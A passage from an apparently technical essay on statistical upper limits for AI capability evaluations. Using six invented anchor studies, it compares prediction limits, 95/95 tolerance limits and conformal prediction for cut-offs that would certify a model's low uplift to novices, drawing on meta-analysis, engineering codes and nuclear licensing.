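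The cautious choice is to calculate the limit from all of the scatter, without subtracting trial noise. A limit on the result of another trial is also a conservative limit on the true outcome. If half of the variance were trial noise, the true outcome of a model at the 43.8 cut-off would exceed 10 points in about 2.4 percent of repetitions instead of 5 percent. Evaluators who want a narrower limit have to estimate how much of the scatter is trial noise, and simulations from another part of medical statistics show how this can go wrong.

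### Coverage when there are few studies

A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same treatment. The usual "random-effects" version assumes that the true effect differs somewhat from study to study, because patients and hospitals differ, and estimates the average. Many statisticians recommend adding a prediction interval for the true effect in a new, similar study. With k studies, the standard formula is

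average effect ± t × √(between-study variance + squared standard error of the average)

The between-study variance is the variance of the real differences, and the standard error reflects uncertainty about the average. The formula applies to a new model's true outcome when all models have the same proxy score, so there is no slope to estimate. The multiplier comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom.

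Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, tested these intervals by simulation. They invented a true average effect and a true between-study variance, drew the results of 3, 5, 7, 10 or 100 studies, and calculated the 95 percent prediction interval. Then they drew the true effect of one more study and checked whether the interval contained it. They did this 10,000 times for each combination of settings. When all the studies had the same size, the standard intervals had the following coverage, in percent:

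| Variance of real differences, compared with trial noise | 3 studies | 5 studies | 7 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten times as large | 99.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| Equal | 100 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 94.9 |
| Half as large | 100 | 95.0 | 89.6 | 87.2 | 94.5 |

The intervals work well with five or more studies when real differences are much larger than the noise. When the real differences are no larger than the noise, intervals from seven or ten studies miss the new effect more than twice as often as they should. Unequal study sizes can make this worse. With equal variances and one study ten times larger than the rest, coverage was about 87 percent for both five and seven studies.

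The likely reason is that the estimated between-study variance often comes out at or near zero by chance, which shrinks the interval to little more than a confidence interval for the average. Coverage is near-perfect with three studies because the multiplier for one degree of freedom is 12.7, which makes most of those intervals too wide to be useful. Partlett and Riley tried several corrections, but none fixed the problem consistently, and they advised caution with such intervals until someone finds a more reliable method.

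These failures do not affect the limit with the 43.8 cut-off, which uses the whole scatter without subtracting trial noise. Under its assumptions, its coverage for the result of another trial is therefore exactly 95 percent, even with six anchors. A developer who subtracts the noise to raise the cut-off loses this exact coverage, and on these results the error rate could more than double.

The cut-off also depends on the choice of multiplier. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies, has no convincing theoretical basis for these intervals, and that one widely used program uses the normal distribution by default. With six studies, the t multiplier makes a two-sided interval about 40 percent wider than the normal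 multiplier does. Le Coent and colleagues also use the normal multiplier. In the invented example, the normal multiplier would raise the cut-off from 43.8 to 47.4 without any new evidence. Theory supports the t multiplier for a straight line fitted to six points, so a developer has no good reason to use the smaller one there.

### What six trials can support

Even an exact formula is reliable only if its assumptions hold. In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, Stijven and Gilbert (2026) studied whether antibody levels can stand in for protection against COVID-19. Their main analysis also had just six data points, from the trials of the Moderna, AstraZeneca, Janssen and Novavax vaccines and two stages of a Sanofi trial. They describe how to calculate a prediction interval for a vaccine's true efficacy, but warn that with so few trials it depends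 on strong assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Researchers can test those assumptions in principle, but the tests have little power with so few trials. Stijven and Gilbert therefore regard the intervals as approximations that may miss their stated coverage, however many trials there are.

More trials don't correct a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape. A 95 percent limit is meant to be exceeded by only one model in twenty, the one with the largest outcome for its score. Six anchors will usually include no such model, so the limit's height depends on the normal curve the developer has assumed. If models are occasionally far more helpful to novices than their scores suggest, the true error rate could be well above 5 percent.

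Stijven and Gilbert also compared the benefit of larger trials with that of more trials. Across the six trials, their best antibody measure had a correlation of 0.88 with vaccine efficacy, with a 95 percent interval from 0.34 to 0.95. When they divided each trial's variances by four, to simulate roughly four times as many participants, the interval narrowed only to between 0.43 and 0.93. When they instead copied each trial four times to imitate a set of 24, it narrowed to between 0.78 and 0.93. Copies contain no new information, so this only illustrates the possible gain, but it suggests that evaluators with a fixed budget would learn more about the relation from additional models than from more participants per model.

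With very few trials, a single one can decide the result. In *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival*, She, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether traces of cancer left after treatment predict how long patients with follicular lymphoma go without getting worse. One of their models gave an R-squared of 0.24 with all four suitable trials, but 0.97 when a trial called FOLL12 was left out. There was a medical argument for excluding FOLL12, because it tested adapting later treatment to each patient's response, and those patients did worse than patients on standard treatment. AI evaluators could probably find a similar argument for excluding an inconvenient anchor. Leaving model E out of the invented example reduces the scatter from 1.41 to 0.96 points, so evaluators would need to decide which anchors count before seeing the results.

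Finally, the 95 percent coverage is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure. Mátrai and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies and recorded what share of all possible true effects each interval covered. When there were few studies, most intervals covered nearly all of the effects and others covered much less than 95 percent, but the average could still be close to 95 percent. A developer fits the relation once and then uses it for each new model, without knowing whether its own anchors have produced a limit with much lower coverage.

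## Bounding most future models: the case for tolerance limits

A developer will apply one cut-off score, from one set of six anchors, to every model it releases for years. If those anchors happened to fall unusually low, or unusually close to the line, the prediction limit will be too low for all of those models.

If the anchor results are unlucky, far more than 5 percent of models can exceed a 95 percent prediction limit. Evaluators could have obtained many different sets of results from six anchors with the same scores as A to F, and each set would give its own limit for models that score 45 on the cheap test. In half of those sets, fewer than 2 percent of such models exceed the limit. But in 16 percent of the sets more than 10 percent exceed it, and in 6 percent of the sets more than 20 percent do. The average over all the sets is 5 percent, which is what a 95 percent prediction limit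 guarantees.

The errors also cluster, because evaluators reuse the same anchors for every new model. A developer that is wrong about one model is therefore probably wrong about others. Drawing fresh anchors for each model would make the errors independent. If a few good uplift studies came to anchor a whole monitoring regime, as SecureBio hopes, several companies could be relying on the same unlucky set of anchors.

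### What a 95/95 limit guarantees

A tolerance limit deals with this by using two percentages. The usual limit, written 95/95, lies above the outcomes of at least 95 percent of models with a given score, with 95 percent confidence. The first percentage is a share of models and the second is a share of anchor sets, so only one anchor set in twenty gives a limit that covers less than 95 percent of models. Equivalently, the limit is an upper 95 percent confidence limit on the 95th percentile of the models' outcomes.

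If the scatter is normal, that percentile lies 1.645 true standard deviations above the true line. Write d for the square root term in the confidence limit, √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx). Then

upper limit = fitted value + k × s

k = d × the 95th percentile of a noncentral t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645/d

An ordinary t distribution is centred on zero and describes an estimate's error divided by an estimated standard deviation. Here the limit has to exceed a target above the line, so the normal variable in the numerator is centred on 1.645/d. Dividing by an estimated standard deviation stretches the upper tail, because the estimate is sometimes far too small. With four degrees of freedom, about one anchor set in eleven gives an s less than half the true scatter. For a single group of n results with no line to fit, d is 1/√n and there are n − 1 degrees of freedom.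 This is the version given in SigmaZone's *math details*, the documentation for a statistics program.

At a score of 29.9, the fitted value is 3.89 and d is 0.545. The noncentrality is 1.645/0.545 = 3.02, and the 95th percentile of that distribution is 7.95. Multiplying 7.95 by d gives a k of 4.33, and multiplying k by 1.409 gives 6.11. Adding the fitted value gives 10.00, so the cut-off is 29.9 and the safety margin is 29.7 points.

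This is close to the bottom of the anchored range, which starts at 20. Of the six anchored models, only A would pass. Model B, with a score of 30 and a measured outcome of 3 points, would just miss. But the tolerance limit is the first of the classical limits that would have held for model E. When calculated from the other five anchors, it is 14.4 points at E's score, above E's measured 12.

More anchors help a great deal at first. The next table again supposes that all of the scatter is real, that the fitted line and s happen to be right, and that additional anchors have the same spread of scores:

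| Anchors | Cut-off score | Safety margin | Models at the cut-off above the threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 29.9 | 29.7 | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 38.8 | 20.8 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 43.8 | 15.8 | 1% |
| 60 | 45.7 | 13.9 | 2% |
| 600 | 47.6 | 12.0 | 4% |

Four more anchors would raise the cut-off by almost nine points. With a very large number of anchors, the margin settles at 11.3 points, the same as for a prediction limit, because it no longer has to allow for uncertainty about the anchors.

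### One line, many readings

Laboratory chemists have the same problem when they calibrate an instrument. They measure a few samples of known concentration, fit a line to the readings, and use it to convert hundreds of readings from unknown samples. Lieberman, Miller and Hamilton (1967), in *Unlimited simultaneous discrimination intervals in regression*, separated the two sources of error. Their method gives a stated confidence that the calibration data will produce intervals of which at least a stated share, over all later readings, contain the true value.

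With few data, this can make the limits very wide. One of their constructions calculates separate allowances for error along the whole line and error in the scatter, then adds them. Converted to a one-sided 95/95 limit for the six invented anchors, it gives 11.9 points even at a score of zero, so it would clear no model. Mee, Eberhardt and Reeve (1991), in *Calibration and simultaneous tolerance intervals for regression*, obtained narrower limits by treating the two errors jointly.

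A developer with a single harm threshold doesn't need these wider limits. The chemists' limits must be right at every point on the line at once because a reading could fall anywhere, whereas the developer needs only one correct cut-off. A cut-off of 29.9 is too high only if the tolerance limit was below 10 at the one unknown score where the true 95th percentile reaches 10, which happens in 5 percent of anchor sets. In the other 95 percent, the cut-off is also sound for every lower score, however many models the developer tests. The developer would need the wider limits to publish an upper limit for each model at its own score.

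Even with a sound 95/95 cut-off, if a developer released a hundred models that all scored exactly at the cut-off, five could be above the threshold without violating the guarantee. A developer could instead require 95 percent confidence that none of its next ten models exceeds its limit. The simplest way is to use a 99.5 percent prediction limit for each model, which allots each one a tenth of the 5 percent error. With six anchors, that lowers the cut-off to 21.0.

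### Buildings and aircraft

Engineers often have to judge a material or a component from a handful of tests, and they have settled on different limits. In structural design, the usual quantity is the characteristic strength, which only 5 percent of specimens should fall below. Engineers find it by taking the average test result and subtracting a factor times the standard deviation. BSI's *EN 1990* (2002), the British edition of the European standard on the basis of structural design, gives the factors in the second column below. The other two columns hold tolerance factors for the same 5 percent point:

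| Tests | Eurocode, variation unknown | Tolerance, 75% confidence | Tolerance, 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3.37 | 3.15 | 7.66 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 2.34 | 3.71 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 2.10 | 2.91 |
| Very many | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

The Eurocode factors are prediction factors. For six tests, the factor is 2.015 × √(1 + 1/6) = 2.18, where 2.015 is the t multiplier with five degrees of freedom. BSI notes that the Eurocode factors give almost the same results as classical statistics with 75 percent confidence. The tolerance factors for three and six tests appear in the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1*. With three tests, requiring 95 percent confidence more than doubles the bound's distance from the average.

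Structural engineers can accept the smaller factors because they then divide the characteristic strength by a further safety factor. The standard also allows them to calculate the final design strength directly, aiming for about one specimen in a thousand to be weaker. The factor is then 6.36 with six tests and 11.40 with four, and with three or fewer the table gives no value if the variation is unknown. A prediction limit that strict would be useless for the invented anchors, because the 99.9 percent limit is 13.2 points at a score of zero.

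Aircraft makers use tolerance limits for the strength of their materials. American airworthiness rules for large aircraft require 95 percent confidence that a given share of the material is stronger than the design value. That share is 90 percent where neighbouring parts could take over the load from a broken one, and 99 percent where a single part carries the load and its failure would destroy the structure. For six tests, the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives tolerance factors of 3.01 for the 90 percent share and 5.06 for the 99 percent share.

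For the invented anchors, the 90/95 level gives a cut-off of 36.1 and the 99/95 level a cut-off of 17.6. The second cut-off is below every anchor's score, so it also assumes that the line stays straight in a range nobody has tested. The aircraft rules are a useful precedent for AI developers because the share that the limit must cover depends on what else would prevent a disaster. A company that monitors how people use its model and can withdraw it has a backup, somewhat like a neighbouring part that can take the load when another fails. A company that publishes its model's weights because of a low test score has no such backup, since it can't withdraw them.

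### Whether 95/95 is too strict

With six anchors, a 95/95 limit clears very few models. Models B, C and D all had measured outcomes below the harm threshold, yet a developer using the 29.9 cut-off would have to run a laboratory trial on each of them or add safeguards. If the cheap test can clear only the weakest models, it avoids few laboratory trials. The cut-off also looks far too cautious if the fitted line and its scatter are treated as exact, since fewer than one model in 100,000 at that score would then be above the threshold.

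But six anchors are too few to estimate the scatter precisely. The 95 percent interval for its true size runs up to 4.0 points. If it were 4.0, the 95th percentile would reach the harm threshold at a score of about 27.6, even with a perfectly known line, and about a fifth of the models at the prediction limit's cut-off of 43.8 would exceed the threshold. The tolerance limit is low because the anchors don't rule out scatter that large.

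If evaluators knew that the scatter was 1.41 points, and only the line was uncertain, the 95/95 cut-off would be 43.7. Almost all of the difference between the prediction limit and the tolerance limit therefore comes from not knowing the scatter, and evidence from outside the anchor studies could reduce that uncertainty. In its standard, BSI similarly advises engineers that it is often better to assume a cautious upper value for the variation than to estimate it from a few tests. When engineers do estimate it, the standard sets a minimum of 10 percent of the average, in case the results agree closely by chance.

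If evaluators could defend an upper value of 2.0 points for the scatter between AI models, the cut-off would be 36.3, which is better than 29.9 even though the assumed scatter is over 40 percent larger than the estimate. But the engineers' upper values come from earlier tests in comparable situations, and AI evaluators have no such record. Cheaper experiments with people might give evaluators a rough idea, if models scatter around those lines about as much as they do in the laboratory. No one has shown this yet, so an assumed upper value is still a guess.

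A developer can also ask for less confidence. A limit that lies above 95 percent of models with 75 percent confidence gives a cut-off of 42.8, only a point below the prediction limit's. The developer then accepts a one-in-four chance that the anchors produce a limit covering too few models. That may be reasonable for a floor beam with another safety factor behind it. For a pathogen, it is hard to see why a developer should accept a one-in-four risk on the anchors but only one in twenty on the models. A developer who picks the percentages after seeing which models would pass can get almost any answer.

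### Fifty-nine reactor calculations

Nuclear regulators are the best-known users of the 95/95 limit. To license a reactor, engineers simulate accidents such as a broken cooling pipe and calculate how hot the metal cladding around the fuel becomes. A common maximum allowed temperature is 1,200 °C. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the engineers run the simulation repeatedly, drawing random values for those inputs each time. In *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, written at Spain's nuclear regulator, Mendizábal Sanz (2024) describes how the rule for judging the results developed.

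In the late 1980s, the American regulator began to accept realistic calculations in place of deliberately pessimistic ones, provided they met the limits with "a high level of probability". Its guidance set that level at 95 percent but barely mentioned the uncertainty from a limited number of runs. A German company, GRS, then introduced a simple method that accounted for this uncertainty, and regulators started to require a stated confidence as well.

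The American statistician Samuel Wilks published the method in 1941. Whatever the distribution, each random run has a 95 percent chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all of n independent runs fall below it is 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.0510 for 58 runs and 0.0485 for 59, so 59 is the smallest number of runs that lets engineers be 95 percent confident that the hottest result lies above the 95th percentile. That result is called a 95/95 limit, and if it is below 1,200 °C, the reactor meets the criterion. With 93 runs they can use the second-highest result, and with 124 the third-highest. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, the approach is popular because it is simple and fits existing regulations well.

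Mendizábal Sanz considers whether regulators should combine the two kinds of uncertainty into one probability, as a prediction limit does, and prefers to keep them separate, mainly because that is stricter at the same percentages. This reason is weak by itself, because a regulator who wants more caution can ask for a 99 percent prediction limit. For the six invented anchors, that gives a cut-off of 30.5, almost the same as the 95/95 limit. With 600 anchors, however, the 99 percent prediction limit still has a margin of 16.0 points, while the 95/95 margin shrinks to 12.0. A tolerance limit is therefore a better choice for a regulator who wants to give developers a reason to pay for more anchor studies.

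Hallee and Metzroth (2017) raised a similar complaint about strictness in the nuclear industry, warning that the 59-run limit may give overly conservative results. In *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, they tested the limit on distributions with known percentiles. For a normal distribution, the true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but their estimate from the highest of 59 runs was 2.313, about 41 percent too high.

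A single set of runs can also mislead. Pal and Makai (2004), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, objected that repeating the search for a tolerance limit has a considerable chance of giving a higher value. The highest of a second 59 runs will exceed the highest of the first 59 half the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns how often the limit covers enough of the distribution, but it gives an engineer with a bad result a reason to try again. Mendizábal Sanz says that trying another sample would invalidate the analysis, and wants regulators to control the random number seed. An AI developer who ran a few more anchor studies only when the first limit came out too high would be doing much the same thing.

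Nuclear regulators, like structural engineers, have safety margins beyond the statistical bound. Mendizábal Sanz defends 95/95 as sufficient partly because the accidents chosen for analysis are worse than most and the temperature limit is set well below the point of real damage. A harm threshold for AI models might have a similar margin, but the developer would have to show that it does.

The greatest obstacle to copying the nuclear method is the number of runs it requires. A reactor simulation is a computer program that can feasibly be run 59 times, but 59 anchor studies at one a year would take 59 years. With only six random results, there is 26.5 percent confidence that the largest lies above the 95th percentile (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.265). At 95 percent confidence, developers could claim to have covered only 61 percent of models. These figures also assume that all six models have the same cheap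 score. If the scores differed, developers would have to rank the anchors' distances from the fitted line, which is itself uncertain.

The cut-off of 29.9 exists only because the calculation assumes that the results follow a normal curve. Mendizábal Sanz recommends that engineers assume results do not follow a chosen curve unless they have strong evidence that they do, or proof that the curve gives the more cautious answer. Six anchors are too few to provide strong evidence that the curve fits.

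## Bounds that assume no error distribution: the case for conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds an upper limit from the ranks of past errors instead of assuming a normal curve, so its coverage is correct whatever distribution the errors follow. The models must still be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new model is like one more random draw from the same group as the anchors. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed the method starting in the late 1990s. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces part of the idea back to Wilks's work on tolerance limits in the 1940s.

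### Ranking the errors of held-out anchors

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses some of the anchors to fit the line and the rest to see how wrong it is. For a one-sided limit with error rate α, the steps are:

1. Divide the anchors at random into a fitting group and a held-out group of n models.
2. Fit the line to the fitting group only.
3. For each held-out model, subtract the fitted value from the measured outcome. A positive error means that the model helped novices more than the line predicted.
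4. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest. Multiply 1 − α by n + 1 and round up to a whole number, k.
5. Add the kth smallest error to the new model's fitted value. The sum is the upper limit.

Suppose the random draw puts B, D and F in the fitting group. These three lie exactly on the line −3 + 0.2 × score, so their errors are zero and don't measure how well the line predicts. The held-out models A, C and E lie 1, 2 and 3 points above it. For an error rate of 25 percent, k is 0.75 × 4 = 3, so evaluators add the largest error, 3 points, to the line. The limit is then 0.2 × score, which reaches the harm threshold of 10 points at a score of 50.

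The proof is short. Evaluators fix the line before they use the held-out models, so the n held-out errors and the new model's unknown error are all calculated in the same way from exchangeable models. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among these n + 1 errors. It is at or below the kth smallest held-out error exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). This probability is at least 1 − α because evaluators rounded k up. Ties between errors can only raise the coverage.

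The proof doesn't require the true relation to be a straight line. If the line fits badly, the held-out errors are large and the limit is high, but the coverage is still correct.

Many descriptions of conformal prediction ignore the sign of the errors, which gives a band of equal width above and below the line. Signed errors suit an inability claim better because they put the whole error rate at the upper end. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also uses signed errors, for a formula that predicts an AI model's performance from its size and training data. It rejects a band that reflects only uncertainty about the fitted formula, for the same reason that a confidence limit can be too low for a single model.

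### How many anchors each guarantee needs

The largest possible k is n, so the highest guarantee with a finite limit is n/(n + 1):

| Held-out anchors | Highest guarantee with a finite limit |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 86% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

With six held-out anchors, evaluators can guarantee at most 86 percent coverage, and only if they fit the line to other data. If they use three of the six to fit the line, they can guarantee at most 75 percent. A one-sided 95 percent limit requires 19 held-out anchors plus at least two to fit the line, which would take at least 21 years at one study a year. A two-sided interval with 2.5 percent error at each end would require 39 held-out anchors.

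With fewer anchors than this, step 4 requires an error that doesn't exist, such as the seventh smallest of six. The convention is then to set the limit at infinity. This is uninformative, because a rise in novices' success rate can't exceed 100 percentage points anyway, but it is honest. A developer who instead adds the largest of six errors and calls the sum a 95 percent limit overstates the guarantee by nine percentage points.

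Splitting a small set also makes the cut-off depend heavily on which models are used for fitting. If A, C and E had been the fitting group, the line would have been −3 + 0.25 × score. All three held-out models lie below that line, by 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 points, so even the largest error is negative, at −1.5. The limit would therefore run below the line and give a cut-off of 58 instead of 50. The 20 ways to divide six anchors into a fitting group and a held-out group of three give cut-offs from 46 to 70. A developer using the cut-off of 70 would clear model E, whose measured outcome was 12.

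All 20 cut-offs carry the same 75 percent guarantee, but only if evaluators choose the split without looking at the results. They must also set the error rate before seeing the results. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) point out that an earlier paper wrongly based its error rate on the number of observed failures. They show that allowing for every possible number of failures makes the bound looser.

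The choice of benchmark can cause the same problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an exercise in which a statistician has two fitted models, keeps the one with the smaller errors on the held-out data, and then uses those same errors to set the limit, which breaks the guarantee. AI evaluators have dozens of benchmarks to choose from and could easily find one that matches six anchors well by chance. To keep the guarantee, they would have to choose the benchmark using only the fitting group, or before running the anchor studies.

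### Using every anchor for both jobs

Full conformal prediction avoids the split by trying out possible outcomes for the new model. Suppose a new model scores 45 and evaluators guess that its outcome is 12 points. They add this pair to the six anchors, fit a line to all seven pairs, and rank the seven errors. If the new pair's error ranks too high, they rule out 12 as an outcome. They repeat this for every possible outcome, and the highest one they can't rule out is the upper limit. Because the line is fitted to all seven pairs in the same way, the errors are exchangeable when the guess is the true outcome, and the proof from ranks applies again.

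With six anchors, evaluators can rule out an outcome if its error would be larger than all six anchors' errors, which would happen by chance one time in seven. This gives an 86 percent limit of 8.9 points at a score of 45, and a cut-off of 50.5. They can't get a 95 percent limit, because even if the outcome were 90 points, its error would still only be the largest of seven, and the chance of that is more than 5 percent.

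Refitting for every possible outcome is easy for a straight line but impractical for a large neural network. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that needs only one fit for each anchor. Evaluators leave out one anchor, fit the line to the others, and add the left-out anchor's error to that line's prediction for the new model. Six anchors give six sums, and the limit is the kth smallest. At a score of 49.0, the line fitted without E predicts 7.28 points, and E lies 2.72 points above that line, so the sum is 10.00. The other five sums are smaller at that score, so 49.0 is the cut-off when k is 6.

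The older jackknife adds the left-out errors to the prediction of the line fitted to all the anchors and has no general guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues show why with a contrived fitting rule that predicts 0 from an even number of data points and 1 from an odd number. If every true outcome is 0 and there are seven anchors, each fit to six of them predicts correctly, so every left-out error is zero. The fit to all seven predicts 1, so the interval contains only 1 and is always wrong. The jackknife+ avoids this by adding each error to the prediction of the line that produced it.

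Its general guarantee is weaker, however, with coverage of at least 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α. The proof compares models in pairs, like teams in a league. For each pair, the line is fitted without either model, and the model with the larger error wins. Different pairs use different lines, so A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. In a league of ten, only four teams can win six or more of their nine games under a strict ranking, but seven can if such cycles are possible. More models can therefore look extreme than in a true ranking, nearly twice as many in the worst case. Barber and colleagues built examples in which coverage falls almost to 1 − 2α, but they usually observed coverage close to 1 − α.

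With only six anchors, this weakness disappears. When evaluators take the largest sum, the new model exceeds the limit only if it beats every other model. At most one of the seven models can do that, so the chance is at most one in seven and the guarantee is the full 86 percent. By the same argument, 19 anchors are enough for 95 percent. Because no anchors are set aside, this method requires at least two fewer studies than splitting.

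Barber and colleagues also describe a stricter version, jackknife-minmax, which adds the largest left-out error to the highest prediction from any of the lines. It guarantees 1 − α in every case, but they found it generally too conservative. For the six invented anchors, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Guarantee | Cut-off score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Split conformal, three held out | 75% | 46 to 70, depending on the split |
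| Full conformal | 86% | 50.5 |
| Jackknife+ | 86% | 49.0 |
| Jackknife-minmax | 86% | 44.5 |
| Any conformal method | 95% | none |
| Normal-theory prediction limit | 86% | 50.4 |
| Normal-theory prediction limit | 95% | 43.8 |

### An average over anchor sets and scores

Like a prediction limit, a conformal bound has the right coverage only on average over anchor sets. For split conformal prediction, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses a result by Vovk to give the exact distribution of coverage across anchor sets.

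With 19 held-out errors, evaluators take the largest as the limit. This limit covers less than 90 percent of future models only if all 19 errors fall in the lower 90 percent of the true distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5 percent. By the same reasoning, there is a 38 percent chance that the limit covers less than 95 percent of models. The share of models covered follows a Beta(19, 1) distribution, which has an average of 95 percent. If the limit is the kth smallest of n errors, the distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

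If its assumptions hold, a normal-theory prediction limit from six anchors covers less than 90 percent of models in 16 percent of anchor sets. A conformal limit needs 19 held-out anchors to be about as dependable, but it does not assume a particular error distribution. With 99 held-out anchors, the chance that the conformal limit covers less than 90 percent of models falls to about 2.5 percent. With only three, a conformal limit with a nominal 75 percent guarantee has a one-in-eight chance of covering fewer than half of future models.

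These figures also require the anchors to be independent draws, a stronger condition than exchangeability. If all the anchored models share a feature that makes them unusually unhelpful to novices, adding more anchors like them won't bring the coverage closer to its target.

Full conformal and the jackknife+ have no such formula. *PRESCCO* (2026), a paper on prediction intervals for patients, notes that without further assumptions, their coverage from one particular set of data can be arbitrarily low. The bad cases that statisticians have constructed are very artificial, and the problem goes away if removing one data point hardly changes the predictions. We can't assume that with only six anchors. Leaving out F moves the line's prediction at a score of 70 from 12.1 to 13.4 points.

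The guarantee also averages over the new model's possible scores. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population split into two groups, one with 90 percent of the people. A method that is always right about the large group and always wrong about the small one has 90 percent coverage. Similarly, a conformal limit could have the right coverage over all models but fail too often for models with low scores, which are the ones a developer would clear. A normal-theory limit has the right coverage at every score if its assumptions hold. Evaluators could calculate a separate conformal limit for each band of scores, but a 95 percent limit would then need at least 19 held-out anchors in every band.

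### Two warnings about small samples

Two December 2025 papers from different fields argue that users of conformal prediction rely too much on the average, and they recommend essentially the same remedy.

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object to the common selling point that the guarantee holds for a sample of any size. In their view, this assumes that a hospital collects fresh data and recalculates the limits before each round of use. In practice, it would do so once and apply the result to many patients. A developer with one set of anchors and a series of new models is in the same position.

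One test of this used microscope images of colon tissue, which a model had to sort into nine types. The researchers trained the model on 10,000 images, then drew many small sets from the rest and used each set to calculate conformal predictions with a 90 percent coverage target. With 10 images per set, 19 percent of the sets gave coverage below 85 percent, although the average over all sets was above the target. The theory predicts 19.7 percent (0.85¹⁰). The shortfall disappeared only when the sets had 200 images.

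Kladny and colleagues recommend a guarantee, also due to Vovk, that gives, with a stated confidence, the coverage users can expect from their one sample. With the sets of 10 images, users can be 95 percent confident of covering only about 74 percent of cases. Kladny and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is useful only with very large samples.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) concerns engineering, where a fast approximation often replaces a slow simulation. Safety may depend on how wrong the approximation is for one part of an aircraft, and engineers may have few simulations of that part. The paper criticises the usual guarantee for bounding only the average coverage. In a simulated example with 100 calibration points and a 90 percent target, about 46 percent of predictors covered less than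 90 percent of cases, and about 10 percent covered less than 86 percent.

The remedy is to choose a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then use the smallest calibration error that satisfies both as the bound. With 100 calibration points and a 90 percent coverage target, the usual method takes the 91st smallest error. To be 95 percent confident of at least 90 percent coverage, an engineer would take the 96th. This bound is a distribution-free tolerance limit. For 95 percent confidence of at least 95 percent coverage, it requires at least 59 observations, the same minimum as in Wilks's method.

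Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues are more optimistic than Kladny and colleagues, and present their guarantee as useful for any sample size. That is hard to accept for six anchors. Even guaranteeing 90 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence takes 29 held-out errors, because 0.9²⁸ is still slightly above 0.05. With fewer, even the largest error doesn't rank high enough to serve as the bound, so the engineer has to lower the minimum coverage or the confidence. With three held-out anchors, the minimum coverage at 95 percent confidence would be 37 percent. That guarantee is correct but too weak to support an inability claim.

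Both papers work with data that cost less to collect than data from anchor studies. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which typically keeps the coverage of a 90 percent limit between 88 and 92 percent. Collecting that many is realistic for images, or for the benchmark scores that *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts with conformal intervals, but not for laboratory trials with human participants.

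### What the normal curve adds

At the 86 percent level, assuming a normal distribution makes almost no difference to the cut-off. Full conformal prediction gives 50.5, and the normal-theory prediction limit gives 50.4. They are this close partly by luck, but the result suggests that dropping the assumption need not change the cut-off much when there are enough data to do so.

Normal theory and conformal prediction differ in the tail: normal theory gives a cut-off of 43.8 at 95 percent and 30.5 at 99 percent, but the conformal limit at 99 percent is infinite. The 99 percent cut-off from normal theory is finite because the assumed normal curve fills in the missing information about rare large errors.

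Assuming normal errors is reasonable if trial noise accounts for most of the scatter, because the chance variation in an anchor study's outcome is close to normal when the study has hundreds of participants. But real differences between models need not be normally distributed, and those differences are what make a model more dangerous than its score suggests.

Suppose that nine in ten models scatter normally around the line, with a standard deviation of 1.41 points, and the other tenth give novices 5 points more uplift than their scores would suggest. Six anchors have a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of including no such model, in which case the evaluators would see nothing unusual. If the anchors gave the same line and scatter as the invented example, the evaluators would set the 95 percent cut-off at 43.8, and about one in ten models with that score would exceed the harm threshold, twice the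 stated error rate. With 19 anchors, the chance of missing every such model falls to 13.5 percent.

A developer with six anchors can therefore defend an 86 percent limit by assuming only exchangeability. To defend a 95 percent limit, it also has to argue that models like the tenth one are very rare, and six anchors can't show whether that is true. The developer should report the 95 percent limit together with the assumption that makes it finite.

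## Bounding the outcome directly from a trial

All the limits so far predict a model's outcome from its score, so they have to allow for differences between models with the same score. A developer can avoid this by running the expensive study on the new model itself and putting an upper limit on the result. This requires no fitted line and no assumption that the model resembles six earlier ones. The limit only has to cover chance variation within the trial.

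### When every attempt fails

The calculation is simplest when each attempt either succeeds or fails, and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance equals 5 percent:

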